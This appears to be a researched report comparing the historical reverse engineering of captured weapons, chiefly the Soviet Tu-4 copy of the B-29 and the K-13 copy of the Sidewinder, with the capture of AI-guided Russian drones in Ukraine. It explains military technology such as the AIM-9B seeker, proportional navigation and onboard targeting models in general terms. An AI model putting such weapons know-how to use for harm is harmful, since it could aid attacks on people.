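# Reverse engineering of captured weapons and aircraft as a precedent for AI in the field

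## What a captured weapon can give a rival

Reverse engineering means working out from a finished object how its makers designed and built it. Companies routinely do this with one another's products. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) notes that few people object if the copier obtained the product legitimately. Rivals rarely get weapons that way, because states tightly control their export. Instead, they get them when a pilot defects, an aircraft crashes, a missile fails to explode, or a government buys weapons from a friendly country that later becomes its enemy.

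Some recovered weapons now carry AI. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from several such drones. They found a camera and a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, but no antenna for communicating with an operator.

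The time an enemy needs to gain the abilities of a captured drone matters to states, as it has with bombers, missiles and cipher machines since the 1940s, and it varies widely. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that an adversary can replicate the hardware of a small drone within weeks. China, however, needed nearly three decades to produce its own version of a British jet engine, even with the British manufacturer's help.

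In all of these cases, the captor is the state that gets hold of a weapon, and the owner is the state that built or fielded it.

### Four gains from capture

A captor can gain a copy of the weapon, a countermeasure to it, a corrected estimate of the owner's strength, or the data left on board. One capture may yield all four, though many yield only one or two. A captor may still benefit greatly even if it never builds a copy.

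A copy is a working product built to the captured design, either exactly or with adaptations. The standard example is the Tu-4 bomber, which Soviet factories modelled on American B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Cheung and colleagues separate several grades of imitation. In the lowest, the copier puts the acquired product into production with almost no development work. They place reverse engineering in the highest grade because the copier has to do real research and fit many domestic parts into a foreign design.

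Developing a countermeasure to a captured weapon requires much less capability than copying it. Technicians who have examined an enemy radar can reprogram a jammer to the right frequency even if they cannot build a radar of that quality themselves. This work is usually called exploitation, which means examining and testing captured equipment to learn how to defeat it, without necessarily copying it. Under the procedures in the U.S. Army's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Technical Intelligence Operations* (2006), exploitation begins when a soldier reports something new on the battlefield and continues at successively higher levels until somebody has produced a countermeasure.

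The U.S. Army regulation *Army Foreign Material Exploitation Program* (1987) defines exploitation a little more broadly, as the analysis, testing and evaluation of foreign equipment and the distribution of the results. The Army wanted this work to provide intelligence, design features to borrow, real enemy equipment to test its own against, and the knowledge to build simulators. A full plan ran from photographs and a first evaluation, through tests of the components and the whole system, to laboratory analysis of parts and materials. Testers needed authorization to destroy an item, a sensible rule when there may be only one specimen. Engineers had 60 working days after finishing to submit a draft report, and reviewers had another 60 to return it. Findings that affected current operations went out at once in a short message.

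Sometimes a captured weapon is useful mainly because it corrects the mistakes of the captor's analysts. During the American intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s, US technical intelligence teams reported that a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile had been misidentified and was much more capable than anyone had assumed. The Americans then changed how they planned and flew helicopter missions. Analysts can also learn that a weapon is less capable than they thought, as the Americans did after a Soviet pilot flew a MiG-25 to Japan in 1976. In both cases the captor gains without building anything, because its commanders can prepare for the weapon's actual capabilities.

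A captured weapon can also give a rival the data stored on it, and newer weapons carry more of it. The Nvidia computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption, according to Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza. Investigators could look at the terrain images that the Russians had loaded for navigation, and at code showing which kinds of object the system could recognize and attack. They had done so by the time The New York Times published its account, seven weeks after the strike. That is fast for work on a captured weapon, and it didn't require a factory.

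The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive on protecting weapons against examination, covers the dangers that an enemy will develop countermeasures, that technology will leak, and that someone will use reverse engineering to alter the system. Alteration matters because a captor may want to use the weapon against its owner. The makers of VGI-9, a Ukrainian targeting system for small drones, guard against this with a PIN code that the crew must enter before each mission. The Pentagon asks its engineers to "prevent or delay" exploitation. This modest goal is probably the right one, because a delay of a few years can be very valuable if the owner has a better weapon by then.

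### Know-how, and the means to use it

Suppose a factory wants to copy a competitor's coffee mug. Its staff can measure the mug to a tenth of a millimetre and have a laboratory identify what is in the clay and glaze. They cast a copy from a mould of the mug, but it comes out too small, because clay shrinks by roughly a tenth as it dries and bakes. They correct for that, and then the handles crack. The competitor's workers know how wet the clay should be, how slowly to heat the kiln, and which batches to throw away before glazing them. The factory's staff can't see any of this in the mug, and the competitor's workers would struggle to write some of it down.

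A captured weapon does not show tacit knowledge, the know-how held by the people and factories that made it. The same is true of other products, so firms that want this knowledge often pay for it separately. Cheung and colleagues describe the "know-how" contracts through which Japanese and South Korean companies caught up with foreign competitors between the 1950s and the 1990s. The companies bought access to manufacturing methods, staff exchanges and blueprints, and used these to learn how to reverse engineer.

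To use what it has captured, a captor needs skills, industry and equipment, which together make up its absorptive capacity. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in 1990 for the ability to recognize outside knowledge, take it in and put it to use. Later writers distinguished finding and understanding outside knowledge from turning it into output. An organization may be good at the first and still be bad at the second.

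China's experience with the Spey engine shows how wide that gap can be. The Spey Mk 202, a 1960s Rolls-Royce engine, powered British Phantom fighters. In 1975 a Chinese state company in Xian signed a deal to produce it under licence. The company acquired sophisticated lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. Even with far more help than any captor gets, the Chinese version, the Qinling II, took nearly three decades. Cheung and colleagues note that this is significantly longer than Western and Russian firms need to develop a new generation of military engines from scratch.

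The delay was due as much to the Chinese factories as to the engine, so it should not be taken as typical of copying. According to the same source, Chinese industry was very poor at absorbing foreign technology until the end of the 1990s, when the authorities began to take the problem seriously. Even so, the delay shows that a country can have a weapon, its drawings and the tools to make it, and still fail to produce it on a useful schedule.

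Foreign technology can also speed up a rival's own projects without leading to a recognizable copy. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment, drawn from classified Soviet documents, of the Western hardware and papers that Soviet agents had collected. The CIA judged that this material saved up to two years on weapons research already at an advanced stage and up to five years on projects that had only begun. These figures are upper limits estimated by an adversary, but they suggest that looking only for copies would miss some of what a rival gains.

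### What an onboard model is

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An image from a camera enters as a grid of numbers. At each step the program multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next step. The last step gives an answer, such as a box around part of the picture and a score for how likely the box is to contain a tank.

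The multipliers are the weights, and they determine what the network does. Before training, they are arbitrary and the network's answers are useless. Developers then run thousands of labelled pictures through the network, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the answers closer to the labels. When training stops, the developers save the weights as a file.

An onboard model is a neural network stored and run on the weapon or vehicle. Besides the file of weights, it needs a computing module, which is a small computer that runs the network, and usually a camera. Many of the Ukrainian modules that CSIS describes are smaller than a bar of soap. The Fourth Law makes one with a camera, board and software for about $50 to $100. The module in the Molniya was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product for robots and machine vision that costs several hundred dollars, according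 to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Armies put the AI model on the drone itself because radio links fail. Both sides in Ukraine jam them heavily, and hills and buildings also block them. A drone that can process its own images needs no link for the parts of the flight that the model handles.

Terrain matching replaces satellite navigation. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images and terrain data onto the drone. In flight, the onboard computer compares them with the camera view to work out where the drone is. Ukraine's long-range drones use this method on routes that often have more than 1,000 waypoints, laid out to avoid Russian air defences.

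Target recognition means finding and classifying objects in an image. A Ukrainian product called ZIR can identify infantry, cars, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away.

The software flies the drone's final approach. In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck, another handles the flight controls, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Those numbers come from Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, though several organizations gave the same range.

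Until recently, a person nearly always chose the target, and Meduza notes that machine vision has been widely used only for the final approach to it. The Zaporizhzhia drone was given more autonomy. Its operators aimed it at a petrol station, where the software was meant to select a target by itself, apparently propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the target. A captor that acquired this ability in full would have gained something that did not yet work very well.

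Not everything in the wreckage is secret. Nvidia told reporters that resellers offer the Jetson Orin widely and that it cannot trace each unit. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reported the same module in a cruise missile (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). Jackson counted nine Nvidia entries, across seven types of weapon, in the Ukrainian database of recovered parts (*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). ZIR's developers trained their model on openly available data and use a free autopilot program. A rival that captures such a system may already have most of the hardware, data and software used to build it.

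The drone does not carry the training pipeline, which consists of the data, code, computers and tests that the owner uses to make and update a model. Ukraine's defence ministry has a large collection of labelled drone footage, and a separate set of test images that includes tanks under netting and in bushes. Vetted companies can train their models on parts of the collection inside a protected system. They have to keep retraining because Russian units change their camouflage and decoys, and an old model gets worse at finding them. In the mug factory comparison, the pipeline is the kiln and the people who run it. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who can read a file of weights can copy it exactly, which is impossible with a mug.

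CSIS argues that Ukraine keeps its lead because Russia can copy the hardware quickly but not the encrypted software. This is plausible, but CSIS gives no figure for how long the software stays protected, and armies do not always use encryption, as the unencrypted Molniya shows.

### Questions for every case

Comparing a 1944 bomber with a 2026 drone only works if one asks the same questions about both. The first is what the captor took and in what condition. Some of the Russian AI drones blew up on arrival, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and an investigator can learn far more from the intact ones. It also matters whether the captor got manuals, spare parts or trained crew.

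A captor may copy a captured weapon, study it for intelligence, leave it in a warehouse, or, if it is an aircraft, fly it against the captor's own pilots for practice.

People measure the time taken to copy a captured weapon from different points. Copying time starts when the captor first has physical access to the weapon. It can end when a copy is first flown or tested, or when the copy enters service, which can be years later. A prototype's first flight shows that engineers understood the design, but a rival has the weapon's abilities only when its units have working copies in useful numbers.

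If a captor did not copy a weapon, the reason may have been damage to the specimen, missing tacit knowledge, weak industry or a shortage of money. Or the captor may not have wanted a copy, in which case the absence of one is not evidence that copying was hard.

How long the captor's gain lasts often depends on how the owner responds. A jammer tuned to a captured radar stops being useful once the owner changes the radar's frequency. Similarly, a netting pattern that fools a captured model may not fool the version the owner trains the following month.

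## The B-29 bomber and its Soviet copy, the Tu-4

Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, by the historian Von Hardesty, reports that in the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft but, by one estimate, only 32 serviceable four-engine bombers. Hardesty relies largely on Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked on the Soviet copy and later wrote about it.

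The American B-29 Superfortress was the most modern bomber of the war. Its crew worked in pressurized cabins, its gunners aimed their turrets by remote control, and it could bomb Japan from bases in China. The Soviet Union asked for B-29s several times under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying weapons to allies, but the United States sent fighters, transports and medium bombers instead.

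### Four bombers in four months

The first B-29 to reach the Soviet Union landed at a naval airfield near Vladivostok on 29 July 1944, after a raid on Manchuria. Hardesty writes that the aircraft, *Ramp Tramp*, had electrical trouble and a radio that could not transmit. The military history website Weapons and Warfare reports that anti-aircraft fire had knocked out two engines, and gives the date as 20 July. *Soviet Bull*, a short account by Michel, a US Air Force wing historian, supports the later date.

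A second bomber, *Cait Paomat II*, strayed over the border on 20 August with its radar not working. The crew parachuted to safety and the aircraft crashed in the hills near Khabarovsk. The *General H. H. Arnold Special* landed near Vladivostok on 11 November, and *Ding Hao!* followed ten days later on three engines. These two and *Ramp Tramp* could fly again because they had landed normally at an airfield, with damage that mechanics could repair.

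The Soviet Union had signed a neutrality pact with Japan in 1941 and was not yet at war with it, so Soviet officials interned American aircraft and crews that landed in the Far East after attacking Japanese targets. They later let the crews slip out through Iran but kept the bombers. The United States made no concerted effort to get them back. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Americans reasoned that three bombers would make little difference to Soviet air power and didn't believe that Soviet industry could copy them.

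The Soviet navy had to learn to fly the aircraft without help from the American crews. Semyon Reidel, a test pilot who knew English, worked from manuals he found on board. He and his technicians used a dictionary to relabel every switch in the cockpit. Test flights ran from January to July 1945, and the bombers performed slightly below the American figures, as expected of worn machines. The navy's commander reported to Moscow that Soviet industry could not make the alloys, engines, electronics or remote-controlled guns.

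Stalin ordered a copy of the B-29 on 22 June 1945 and allowed two years for it. He gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, a leading aircraft designer whom the secret police had imprisoned in the 1930s on an absurd charge of selling a design to the Germans. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, oversaw the project.

Tupolev's engineers used each of the four aircraft differently. They dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* in a Moscow hangar and kept *Ding Hao!* intact on the ground for reference. *Ramp Tramp* continued to fly, to train crews and collect data. They salvaged parts from the wreck of *Cait Paomat II*. The dismantled aircraft and the reference aircraft came from the same production batch, with serial numbers seven apart, so if something looked odd on one, the engineers could check the other to see whether it was part of the design.

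The Soviets may also have had some help from espionage. *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a defector who said that the Soviets already had partial B-29 blueprints in 1943. Hardesty also mentions stolen technical material. Neither source shows that espionage made much difference to the copy.

### From parts to drawings

Tupolev first inspected the aircraft on the night of 10 July 1945 and got stuck in the narrow duct connecting its pressurized compartments. His teams then took it apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order.

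Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Soviet workers copied the B-29. They separated the large assemblies and broke them down into single pieces. They measured, photographed, weighed and described each piece in detail, down to the fasteners, and specialists analysed its material. A design team then took charge of preparing the piece for manufacture, and a factory received orders to produce it.

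The aircraft had some 105,000 parts, and about a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings of them. Some accounts wrongly give 105,000 as the number of drawings. The production drawings reached the main factory, in Kazan, in April 1946, according to the history website Nuclear Companion. That was about 40 weeks after Tupolev's first inspection, so the draughtsmen averaged roughly one drawing each per week.

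Getting the parts made was harder. Tupolev had to coordinate 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organizations, many of them outside the aviation ministry. He persuaded the government to make one senior official in each ministry, often a deputy minister, answerable to Beria for late or poor deliveries. For every part on order, a dispatcher filled out four cards, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the supplier's ministry and the factory. Two floors of Tupolev's offices held an exhibition with a booth for each major component. Each booth showed the name of the manager responsible and had a telephone line to the factory.

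Stalin had banned changes to the design because a change to one part tends to force changes in the parts around it. If a pump is slightly larger than the original, its bracket no longer fits, and the new bracket may leave no room for a pipe. With hundreds of factories working at once, a few such changes could have delayed the whole aircraft. The ban also stopped suppliers from sending parts they already made. Some lobbied to do so, but Tupolev usually insisted on the Boeing sample.

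Soviet engineers copied a repair patch on the B-29's fuselage and the exact colour of its interior paint, although they knew that these details did nothing for the aircraft. They wanted to keep Beria's police from accusing them of ignoring Stalin's order, while Tupolev quietly departed from the original in places that mattered more. Popular stories make the copying sound mindless, and in one of them workers even reproduced the flak damage in the wings. Hardesty considers this an exaggeration, but when he interviewed Kerber in 1991, Kerber told him that the stories were partly true.

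### A sixteenth of an inch

The standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 mm. Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and could not produce sheet of that thickness.

Suppose an engineer had to choose between 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm sheets to copy one American panel. The thinner sheet would be about 5.5 percent lighter than the original and about 5.5 percent weaker in tension. But parts of an aircraft's skin also have to withstand compression, and the load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness. The thinner panel would therefore buckle at a load about 16 percent lower than the American one. The thicker panel would withstand about 46 percent more load before buckling but weigh 13 percent more.

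Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy to fly as far with the same load, and always choosing the thinner one would have left some panels too weak. Tupolev's engineers therefore had to calculate how strong each part needed to be before they chose the metal for it. They used skin between 0.8 mm and 1.8 mm thick, which made the structure stronger than the original in some places.

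The sources disagree about how far the conversion to metric units went. Hardesty writes that Tupolev decided early not to convert the American measurements because it would take too long, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that every drawing included the conversion. Both agree that the sheet metal came in Soviet thicknesses and that the engineers controlled the weight remarkably well. Hardesty puts the Tu-4's weight only one percent above the B-29's. FAS gives the Tu-4's empty weight as 35,270 kg, so the difference was about 350 kg.

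This part of the work was closer to designing than to copying. The engineers could measure how thick a panel was, but they had to work out for themselves how much of that thickness it needed. They could do this because the Soviet Union had been building large aircraft since before the war.

Some materials were harder to copy than the dimensions. Chemists had to identify American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, and factories then had to change their methods to make something similar. Soviet industry could not produce tyres large enough for the landing gear, so Moscow sent agents to buy them on the war surplus market in the West. According to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, most Western aviation experts had dismissed a German newspaper's November 1946 report of a Soviet B-29, but many were speechless when they heard that the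 Soviet government had been shopping for B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

### Soviet engines and American gunsights

The engine was the largest exception to Stalin's ban. The B-29 had four Wright R-3350s of 2,200 horsepower each. Soviet factories had built other Wright engines under licence for years and had developed new versions of their own, so the Soviet designer Arkadiy Shvetsov could offer an engine of the right size, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK. The Soviets therefore didn't have to copy the R-3350, but according to FAS they did copy the B-29's turbo-supercharger, which compresses the thin air at high altitude, and its heat-resistant bearings.

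This probably spared them years of work, judging by China's later struggle with the Spey engine. Tupolev avoided a similar delay only because the Soviet Union had already paid to learn from Wright, so the quick copying of the B-29 depended partly on legal technology transfer from before the war.

The new engines still had problems with overheating, and propellers failed often. During one flight the test pilot A. G. Vasil'chenko had an engine fire and ordered his crew of 11 to jump. Nine had left when the fire went out by itself, and he landed safely. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws, and it mentions that aircraft's engine fires and propeller trouble. Copying is a doubtful explanation for the fires, at least, because the Tu-4 had a different engine. More likely, two related engines had similar troubles when their makers rushed them into service.

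The Soviets also replaced the B-29's .50-calibre machine guns with their own 23 mm cannon, which fired much heavier shells. This improved the armament and meant they didn't have to set up production of an American gun and its ammunition.

They had no such substitute for the system that aimed the guns. On older bombers, gunners often fired through openings in the fuselage, but the B-29's pressurized cabin couldn't have large openings. Its gunners sat behind transparent domes and looked through sights. Analog computers from General Electric pointed guns elsewhere on the aircraft at the same target, allowing for the distance between the sight and the guns and for how far the target would move before the bullets arrived. One gunner could control several turrets.

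Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this system the biggest challenge of the programme in many ways, because it needed intricate parts and switches that had never been made in the Soviet Union. Western observers thought it was beyond Soviet abilities, but a team under the engineer I. I. Toropov produced a working version, which amazed even Tupolev. This is the best evidence that Soviet engineers could master unfamiliar technology from a captured example, because they had no licence or similar domestic product to work from.

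### How long the copy took

The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. The table gives the copying time both from the first B-29 landing in the Soviet Union and from Stalin's order.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the first landing | Time since Stalin's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First B-29 lands near Vladivostok | 29 July 1944 | – | – |
| Stalin orders the copy | 22 June 1945 | 11 months | – |
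| Drawings reach Kazan | April 1946 | about 21 months | about 10 months |
| First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 28 February 1947 | 31 months | 20 months |
| First flight | 19 May 1947 | 34 months | 23 months |
| Tu-4 enters service | 1949 | 4½ to 5½ years | 3½ to 4½ years |

The two years often given for the Soviet copying of the B-29 cover only the time from Stalin's order to the first flight. The Soviets had possessed a B-29 for almost a year before the order, and their air force waited about two more years after the first flight for working bombers. The entry into service is the least certain date in the table. FAS puts the first deployments in 1949, while Hardesty writes that the Tu-4 became truly operational in 1948 and 1949.

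The programme looked more advanced in public than it was. On 3 August 1947 three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow, and foreign observers took them for the interned American bombers. A fourth aircraft, the Tu-70, convinced the observers that the Soviets had copied the B-29, because it was a passenger version that no American factory had built. But the Tu-70's builders had needed American parts to get it into the air, and they used the wings and tail of the dismantled *General H. H. Arnold Special*.

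Having a finished aircraft to copy did not let Soviet industry move much faster than Boeing had. FAS's *B-29 Superfortress* dates the bomber's design to 1940 and its first flight to 21 September 1942. That is 21 to 33 months, depending on when in 1940 the work began, compared with 23 months for the Tu-4. The B-29 entered combat on 5 June 1944, some 20 months after its first flight, and the Tu-4 took at least as long to reach its regiments.

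The American programme had advantages, though. It cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project, and drew on an economy the war had not damaged. The Soviet Union had just lost millions of people and much of its industry. The Tu-4 was its most expensive aviation project up to that time, and workers at Kazan put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

A fairer comparison is with the bomber the Soviets could have designed themselves. According to Ingenium, their long-range air force did not expect to have such a bomber in service until the early 1950s. Copying the B-29 therefore saved perhaps one to four years.

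According to archive figures from the Russian writer Nikolay Yakubovich, cited by Nuclear Companion, Soviet factories built only 17 Tu-4s in 1948, then 161 in 1949, 312 in 1950 and a peak of 421 in 1951. By 1950 the Soviet air force had nine regiments with 32 Tu-4s each, or 288 aircraft.

Historians still disagree about how many Tu-4s were built. Many books and websites give 847, and Hardesty reports an archival figure of 845. Yakubovich's figures add up to 1,296, close to an old Western estimate of about 1,300. The higher number is more convincing. The Kazan factory's own records show 644 aircraft, and estimates for the second factory, in Kuibyshev, come to about 480. Together these make more than 1,100, without the third factory, in Moscow. The lower figure may be the number in service at one time, because Hardesty uses it for the size of the fleet.

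### An outdated bomber and a better industry

By the time the Soviets had the Tu-4 in large numbers, jets were making it obsolete. Soviet factories built about 85 percent of all Tu-4s between 1950 and 1952, by Yakubovich's figures. American B-29 losses in the Korean War showed how vulnerable such bombers had become, and Soviet commanders concluded that the Tu-4 was vulnerable too. In 1954 the air force began replacing it with the Tu-16, a jet bomber.

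The Tu-4 also could not do the job Stalin most wanted it for, because it could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. It could, however, strike targets in Europe, the Near East and Japan, and on 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without it the Soviet Union would have had nuclear weapons but, for many years, no way to deliver them. Although the copy had only a few useful years ahead of it, the United States took the threat seriously enough to build expensive air defences, including Nike anti-aircraft missiles.

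Stalin cancelled the "64", a bomber Tupolev was already designing, in favor of the Tu-4. Tupolev believed the 64 would beat the B-29. It was projected to carry 4,000 kg of bombs for 6,500 km, while the Tu-4, once built, carried 3,000 kg for 5,400 km. But the 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Soviet industry was weak in these fields, and a better airframe would not have fixed that. Stalin was probably right that the copy would arrive sooner, even if Tupolev was right that he could design a better aircraft.

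Copying the B-29 also trained Soviet suppliers better than a domestic design would have. A supplier who struggles to make an instrument for a domestic bomber can ask the designer to accept a simpler one. Tupolev's suppliers mostly could not, because the American part was the standard and an inspector could compare theirs with it directly. They had to learn to make new alloys, plastics and electronics to a consistent quality. Consistency had been a particular weakness. During the war, Soviet factories built 33,000 Il-2 ground attack aircraft with largely unskilled labour, but the quality of their more complex aircraft often fell well short of the prototypes.

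They did not overcome this weakness quickly. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) describes aircraft leaving the assembly hall unfinished, so that workers had to install engines, guns and landing gear outdoors. The CIA's analysts suspected a shortage of parts or pressure to meet the schedule. Their informant also counted about 70 Tu-4s on the airfield, which the analysts took for roughly a month's production. Kazan never built more than about 15 a month, so the crowded airfield was probably a sign of delays.

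It is hard to measure how much of the later progress came from the Tu-4, because Soviet industry was also learning from German engineers and captured German designs in the same years. But the factories that had built the Tu-4 went straight on to more advanced bombers. Kazan started producing the Tu-16 in 1953, the Moscow factory the four-jet M-4 in 1954, and Kuibyshev the Tu-95, a long-range turboprop, in 1955. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme, adopted Tupolev's system of making a senior official in each ministry answer for that ministry's deliveries.

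## The Sidewinder missile and its Soviet copy, the K-13

In September 1958 China obtained a Sidewinder, an American weapon far simpler than the B-29. The Sidewinder is a short-range missile that one aircraft fires at another, and it steers towards the heat of the target's engine. The version in use that year, later named the AIM-9B, was less than three metres long and five inches in diameter. Soviet engineers received China's specimen in 1959, and their copy, the K-13, entered service within about two years.

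### The fighting over the Taiwan Strait

In August 1958 the People's Republic of China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the two sides' fighters fought over the strait. The mainland's MiG-17s could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American-made F-86 Sabres, which often could not get close enough to use their guns. The United States therefore rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan and adapted the Sabres to carry them. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* calls this surprising, because the US Navy had only recently received the missile.

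Most accounts date the Sidewinder's first combat to 24 September, though Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, gives 22 September. According to Young, 20 MiGs stayed at high altitude until their pilots assumed the Sabres were short of fuel, then descended to a couple of thousand feet above them. The Sabres pitched up and fired from a little more than a mile away. Young credits the missiles with downing four to six MiGs. According to a Chinese-language report cited by The War Zone, the Sabres fired six missiles and downed four MiGs over Wenzhou Bay, about 120 miles from Quemoy.

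According to the popular story, one Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 without exploding and stuck in its fuselage, and the pilot flew home with it. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) and, more briefly, The War Zone give this version. MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets* moves the event to 28 September. But the historians Shen and Xia (2012), who used Chinese and Russian documents to study Soviet aid to China's nuclear programme, write only that a missile fired near Wenzhou landed and failed to explode. *Maoism Goes Global*, a chapter on Mao's foreign policy, also describes the missile coming down over China and does not mention a MiG.

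The MiG's role is therefore the least certain part of the story. The missile's good condition makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. A missile that fell several kilometres to the ground would probably have been badly crushed.

There is better evidence that the Soviet specimen came from China. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his son Sergei, a rocket engineer, both wrote that it did. A rival account credits Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow and had negotiated Sweden's purchase of the Sidewinder. He did leak information about the missile, which may have helped, but all known Soviet accounts credit the Chinese specimen.

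### Moscow asks for the missile

Soviet advisers in China told Moscow about the Sidewinder, and Moscow asked to examine it. According to Shen and Xia, the Chinese at first did not respond, then said they could not hand it over because they were studying it. According to *Maoism Goes Global*, the Chinese claimed they couldn't find it. Meanwhile, Soviet deliveries to China continued. In late November 1958, four sets of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles reached Beijing, one of them for Chinese engineers to copy.

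Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father, Nikita, lost patience in February 1959 and held back instructions for the R-12, a ballistic missile that the Soviet Union had agreed to share. According to Sergei, the Chinese then found the Sidewinder immediately. Shen and Xia also describe the pressure over the R-12, but they cite Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, whose account of the American missile mentions neither the R-12 nor a delay. Sergei may be the only source for this part of the story.

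The missile arrived incomplete. Shen and Xia report that the Chinese had reassembled it improperly and that the heat-sensing element of the homing system was missing. According to *Maoism Goes Global*, the whole guidance system was missing. Khrushchev remembered that it lacked some "little buttons", which he thought had something to do with the magnetic field. By his account, his engineers had to develop a new alloy and miniaturize some batteries to replace them, which took a long time and cost a lot. Khrushchev was not an engineer, and his memory of the batteries is odd because the Sidewinder used a gas-driven generator. But the seeker contained a magnet, so his "buttons" may well have come from there.

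Khrushchev suspected that the Chinese had either lost the parts or kept them. The impact may instead have damaged them, since the seeker is in the missile's nose, which would have hit the MiG or the ground first.

The quarrel also affected a much larger transfer of technology. The Soviet Union had promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb by June 1959, and Shen and Xia write that Khrushchev decided to break this promise partly in retaliation over the Sidewinder. He had other reasons, including China's failure to consult him before shelling Quemoy. In its official letter, the Soviet Union gave negotiations with the West on banning nuclear tests as the reason. The missile was probably a minor cause, but China still risked a great deal by holding on to a weapon for a few months when it could not yet copy it.

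### How the AIM-9B works

A small mirror telescope behind the missile's glass nose focused infrared radiation onto a lead sulphide detector, whose electrical resistance dropped when the radiation struck it. The detector responded well only to very hot objects, so a pilot had to fire from behind the target, where the hot metal of its jet pipe was in view.

A single detector can measure how much heat arrives but not where it comes from, so the missile has a spinning disc in front of the detector. Half of the disc has alternating clear and opaque stripes, and the other half dims the light evenly by 50%. Light from a small hot object off to one side therefore flickers during part of each turn, and the timing of the flicker gives the object's direction from the centre of the view. A large warm cloud covers many stripes at once, so its light flickers much less, although bright clouds could still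 mislead the early missiles.

The disc and the mirror spin together as a gyroscope, a fast-turning wheel that keeps pointing the same way even when the missile around it turns. Electric coils act on the wheel's magnet to keep the wheel spinning and to tilt it towards the target. The faster the target moves across the view, the stronger the current needed to tilt the wheel, so the current measures how fast the line from the missile to the target is turning.

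The missile uses this measurement to steer. Sailors know that if another ship gets closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships are going to collide. The Sidewinder tries to bring about such a collision by turning in proportion to any change in the bearing:

missile's turning rate = N × turning rate of the line to the target

The missile turns N times as fast as the line from the missile to the target swings, where N is a fixed number, typically between three and five. If N is 3 and the line swings right by one degree per second, the missile turns right by three degrees per second. The swing slows as the missile turns, and once the swing stops, the missile is on course to meet the target at a point ahead of the target's current position. Engineers call this method proportional navigation. It does not require the target's distance or speed, so the missile needs no radar to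 measure them.

Hot gas from a small burning charge moves the missile's four steering fins, which sit behind the nose. The gas pushes each fin with a chosen force, whereas a more conventional mechanism would set the fin to a chosen angle. In thin air the fin swings further before air pressure balances the push, so the same command produces roughly the same turn at any altitude. The designers therefore did not need to add instruments to measure speed and air density.

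The missile must also avoid rolling quickly about its long axis. If it made a quarter turn between a command to steer up and the movement of the fins, it would steer sideways. To prevent this, each of the four tail fins has a hinged flap at its outer rear corner, with a notched metal wheel inside. The slipstream catches the notches and spins the wheel at high speed, which makes it a gyroscope. When the missile starts to roll, the wheel resists tilting and pushes the flap into the airstream, where air pressure on the flap slows the roll. These wheels, called rollerons, need no wiring or electrical power.

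The warhead weighed about 10 pounds and could destroy an aircraft from roughly 30 feet away. A proximity fuse set it off during a near miss, so the guidance did not have to be accurate enough for a direct hit.

### Why it was easy to copy

The Sidewinder was simple partly because its inventors had little money. William McLean led the work at China Lake, a US Navy weapons station in California, on a small unofficial budget. According to Young, McLean wanted a missile no larger than an existing 5-inch rocket, and his team mostly used materials from the Navy's stocks or adapted existing items. The Navy's weapons bureaus preferred large radar-guided missiles and tried several times to end the project.

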